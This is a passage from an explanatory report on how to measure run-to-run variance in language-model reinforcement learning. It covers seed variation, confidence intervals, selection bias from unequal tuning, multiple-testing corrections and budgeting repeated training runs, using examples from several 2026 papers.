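Sharing larger parts of the pipeline probably helps more. In the gradient-regularisation experiments described earlier, scores varied widely between repeats of the whole pipeline, but the new method's lead over the KL penalty, measured within each repeat, varied much less.

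### What repeated training has shown

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether training or testing causes more variation, but the two teams repeated different things and compared training variation with different kinds of testing error. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, attribute most of the variation on individual benchmarks to testing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* puts training variation at roughly twice the sampling error.

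Raoof and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that repairs software and works in a computer terminal. Their three runs began from the same model and used the same data, but the team saved the weights at different steps and used a different learning rate in one run. Average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the core benchmarks and from 26.5% to 28.5% on the others. The team tested only one of the three models twice, and its two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on a benchmark with 50 tasks.

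The team's conclusion about testing noise is less secure than it sounds. Based on the reported standard errors, testing noise accounts for about 30% to 60% of the variance between the three runs on each of three development benchmarks, and about three quarters of the variance in the average. These estimates are very rough because there are only three runs. The team describes the spread between runs as slightly larger than the testing noise.

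*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports repeated runs of supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The team trained one configuration to reason in Greek with three seeds, and the resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The models always chose the most probable token, so randomness in generating answers contributed almost nothing to this spread. The sampling error of ±3.4 points comes from the choice of 1,000 test questions. If ±3.4 points is a 95% interval, its standard deviation is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between training runs is about two and a half times as large.

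The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs, because that model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. If one run in three fails like this, a team that trains three models has a 30% chance of seeing no failures, which would lead it to greatly underestimate σ.

Even without this problem, three runs leave σ very uncertain. The Greek team calculates a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the estimated σ, they would need 11 runs per method for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points. They would need 3 runs per method if σ were at the low end of the interval and about 400 if it were at the high end.

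The GRPO runs in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* come closer to measuring the seed's effect in reinforcement learning. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points for pass@1 (scores around 8%) and 2.3 points for pass@256 (scores around 45%). In the Greek study, accuracy varied by 7.7 points across seeds, but the median length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A standard deviation therefore applies to one combination of model, training recipe and measure, so using one from another paper is risky.

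### Three reported gains

The rarity-weighted variant of GRPO led by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points on pass@256, an average of 3.4. An interval over runs uses the spread of these three differences, s:

average difference ± t·s/√n,

where n is the number of pairs and t is 4.30 for three pairs (it approaches 1.96 as pairs are added). The result is an interval from 0.8 to 6.0 points. For pass@1, the average gain is 0.1 points and the interval runs from −1.8 to 2.1. The team designed the method to preserve rare solutions, so a gain that appears only with many attempts makes sense. A Llama model trained with one seed showed the same pattern, with a gain of 3.4 points on pass@256 and a loss of 0.1 on pass@1. The evidence supports a claim about repeated sampling but not one about single answers.

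Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, reports a much larger lead that nearly disappeared when more seeds were added. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems in ten consecutive stages of 20 updates. The baseline continued each stage from the last checkpoint, while a method called CARE used a record of earlier stages to decide which checkpoint to keep and how long to train next. With the 7-billion-parameter model and REINFORCE, CARE led the baseline by 14.1 points over three seeds, but by only 2.0 points (13.8% against 11.8%) over five. If the first three results did not change, CARE must have trailed by about 16 points on average in the two added seeds. Lin attributes the early lead to a single successful run.

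Replacing REINFORCE with GRPO removed what was left of the lead. Over five seeds, GRPO alone scored 20.7% and GRPO with CARE scored 20.4%.

Lin finds stronger support for CARE at 3 billion parameters, where it averaged 9.5% against 4.9%. The differences for the five seeds were 11.1, 10.2, 1.7, 1.7 and −1.6 points. Lin's interval of 0.4 to 8.9 comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the five differences with replacement and averages each sample. With so few values, bootstrap intervals are often too narrow. The t formula above gives −2.4 to 11.7, which includes zero. A test that reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination gives a p-value of 0.125, and the lowest p-value it can give with five pairs is 0.0625. A gain at 3 billion parameters is plausible, but these results don't prove it.

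(The bootstrap fails completely with one run. For a reference method that Lin ran once, the table gives an interval from 25.9 to 25.9.)

An average can also hide the failure of a single run. When Lin combined GRPO with a rule for stopping each stage early, two of three seeds improved on GRPO alone. The third collapsed in the last stage and lowered the average to 17.0%, below the 20.7% for GRPO alone.

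The third case is an agent that learns to keep notes in files. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on shopping, programming, web research and machine-learning tasks too long for its context window. The note-keeping agent succeeded on 54.4% of the test tasks, compared with 48.0% for the best alternative, which learned to compress its history into summaries. The two were nearly tied on shopping, and the largest gap, 14.1 points, was on machine learning.

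With 128 test tasks of each kind, the standard error of the 6.4-point lead is about 2.5 points if the two sets of results are independent. The choice of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead. Variation between training runs could still explain it, since the main comparison reports one success rate per method and no spread between runs. If each rate comes from one run, the lead is statistically significant only if the standard deviation between runs, σ_run, is below about 1.5 points. If each rate were an average of five runs, σ_run could be as high as 3.2 points and the lead would still be significant.

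One of the other trained methods, which used memory tools, succeeded on 16.7% of shopping tasks, while the two leading methods exceeded 97%. Readers cannot tell from a single success rate whether the method is weak or the run failed to learn. But Luo and colleagues offer evidence that the method is weak, since its model tried the memory tools in only 53 of 261,941 responses during training.

### Gains created by unequal tuning

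Choosing the best of several training runs inflates a score, just as choosing the best of several prompts does. If ten settings are equally good and a team trains one model with each, the best model will score about 1.54σ above the average. With σ = 5, that is 7.7 points.

| Settings tried, one run each | Expected lead of the best over the average | In points, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 4.2 |
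| 5 | 1.16σ | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 9.3 |

A team that tries ten settings for its new method and three for the old one can expect to find a gain of about 3.5 points even if the two methods are identical. If it runs the old method only once, with default settings, the false gain averages 7.7 points.

Choosing a model on a validation set and reporting its score on a separate test set protects against luck with particular questions, but not against a lucky training run. A model from a lucky run really is better, so it will usually score well on the test questions too. To remove this luck from the result, the team has to train again with the chosen setting and new seeds. The team should leave the tuning run's score out of the final average because it selected that score for being high.

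Equal tuning is fairer but does not settle how much tuning to do, and the better method can depend on the answer. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score as a function of the number of settings tried. If a team has tried B settings and sorts the scores from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_B, the expected best of k random trials is

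Σ vᵢ·[(i/B)^k − ((i−1)/B)^k].

The bracketed term is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of k scores drawn with replacement. Suppose five trials of method A scored 40, 44, 46, 47 and 48, and five trials of method B scored 30, 38, 45, 50 and 52.

| Trials allowed | Expected best for A | Expected best for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| 2 | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 47.6 | 50.9 |

Method A is the better choice for someone who can do only one run, and Method B is better for someone who can do two or more. However, the curve does not distinguish good settings from lucky runs. Method B's results could be more spread out because it is sensitive to its settings or because its results vary between runs even with the same settings. Repeating a few settings would show which.

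### Testing several methods or benchmarks

If a method has no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value must be below 0.005 to count as significant.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and detects more real effects. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results pass and the third does not. Bonferroni's method would accept only the first.

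Stricter significance thresholds require more runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method for a single test, but 26 with a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. Naming one main measure before training avoids the extra runs, and the other measures can then serve as supporting evidence.

The same issue arises when many options are ranked without formal tests. Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of training tasks for reinforcement learning, with one run for each, and the average scores ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%. The three similar runs described above used the best source and had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If the other seven sources were equally good, their scores would be expected to span about 2.9 points by chance. They spanned 3.3 points, so their order may mean very little.

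The best source stands out even though its headline score is the highest of three runs. The average of those runs, 20.9%, is still 3.4 points above the second-best source. But this conclusion relies on a standard deviation estimated from the same three runs, so running the top two sources again would be more informative than testing a ninth.

### A study with 24 runs

Suppose a team can do 24 training runs to compare a new method with an old one. It could reasonably use four runs per method for tuning, each with a different setting, and choose the best setting for each method on validation questions. It would then use the remaining 16 runs to train each method at its chosen setting with eight new seeds, and test those 16 models on questions it has not used for tuning.

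How the study divides its training budget between tuning and repeat runs determines the smallest gain it can reliably detect. The figures below assume an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size and account for the uncertainty in estimating σ from the final runs.

| Tuning runs per method | Repeats per method | Detectable gain, σ = 5 | Detectable gain, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
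| 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 3 | 15 | 6.1 |

Skipping tuning gives the most precise comparison, but both methods may be badly configured. Four tuning runs are enough to try only about four learning rates, and they don't reliably show which is best. If one setting is truly 5 points better than another and σ = 5, comparing a single run of each identifies the better setting 76% of the time. Using nine runs for tuning leaves too few repeats to detect anything but a very large gain. If earlier work has established good settings for both methods, the team can use some of the tuning runs for repeats instead.

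With σ = 5, even the balanced plan would usually miss gains of two or three points. An observed gain of 3 points would have an interval from about −2.4 to 8.4, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a large improvement. The team should report that interval and not conclude that the methods are equal. Pairing the eight repeats, if possible, would lower the detectable gain from 7.5 to about 5.8 points if the correlation within pairs is 0.5.

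Researchers should set the number of seeds before the final runs begin. Adding seeds until a result becomes significant raises the false-positive rate above the stated 5%, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Lin's extra seeds were useful because they tested an existing lead, and Lin reported the smaller figure.

Each run in the small study described earlier took 21 processor-hours, so 24 runs would take about 500. Raoof and colleagues used 24 processors for about 46 hours for their main reinforcement-learning run, or about 1,100 processor-hours. It would take about 26,500 processor-hours to do 24 runs of that size.

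### When repeats are too expensive

Researchers who train large models say they cannot do this kind of replication. Twenty-four of the 16,000-GPU-hour runs in the ScaleRL study would have used 384,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as the whole project. The Greek team calculated that it needed 11 or 40 runs per method but could not do that many. There is also a scientific argument against repeats. Two long runs might show that one method overtakes another later in training, which 24 short runs cannot show.

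These are good reasons not to repeat a large run, but they do not make a single run's result more certain. Teams have found several partial substitutes for repeated runs.

The simplest way to estimate variation between runs is to repeat one configuration a few times and use the spread of its results as the margin of error for other configurations, as the ScaleRL team did. This margin may be too small for less stable methods. Earlier runs with similar settings, such as the three by Raoof and colleagues, can also provide an estimate and require no extra training. They may overstate the noise, because any effect of the differences in settings adds to the spread.

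Pooling runs from different experiments can provide more evidence. In the Greek study, only one accuracy effect passed the check against seed variation, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training. The team estimated it across 15 separately trained models, with a p-value of 0.0008. Researchers can plan for pooling by training eight models that cover every combination of three yes-or-no choices. Each choice then splits the models into two groups of four, so the same eight runs can be used for three comparisons. This works best when the effect of each choice doesn't depend on the others, which was not the case for the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation in the puzzle experiments described earlier.

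Researchers can also measure σ on a smaller model, but the value may not hold for a larger one. Outcomes can also fall into two distinct groups, as they did with random rewards, and a standard deviation from a few small runs would describe that pattern badly.

Large effects need fewer training runs to confirm. Raoof and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average score by about 18 points. Variation between runs would have to be extremely large to produce that gain by chance. They estimate that reinforcement learning alone added about 5 points on the core benchmarks. This is well above the 2-point spread they measured, but confidence in this smaller gain depends more on whether three runs captured the usual variation.

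Some claims don't need repeated training runs. If a company is choosing between two finished models, careful testing can show which one works better. Repeated runs become necessary when a paper recommends a training method to others, because they will have to train their own models and may get different results by chance.
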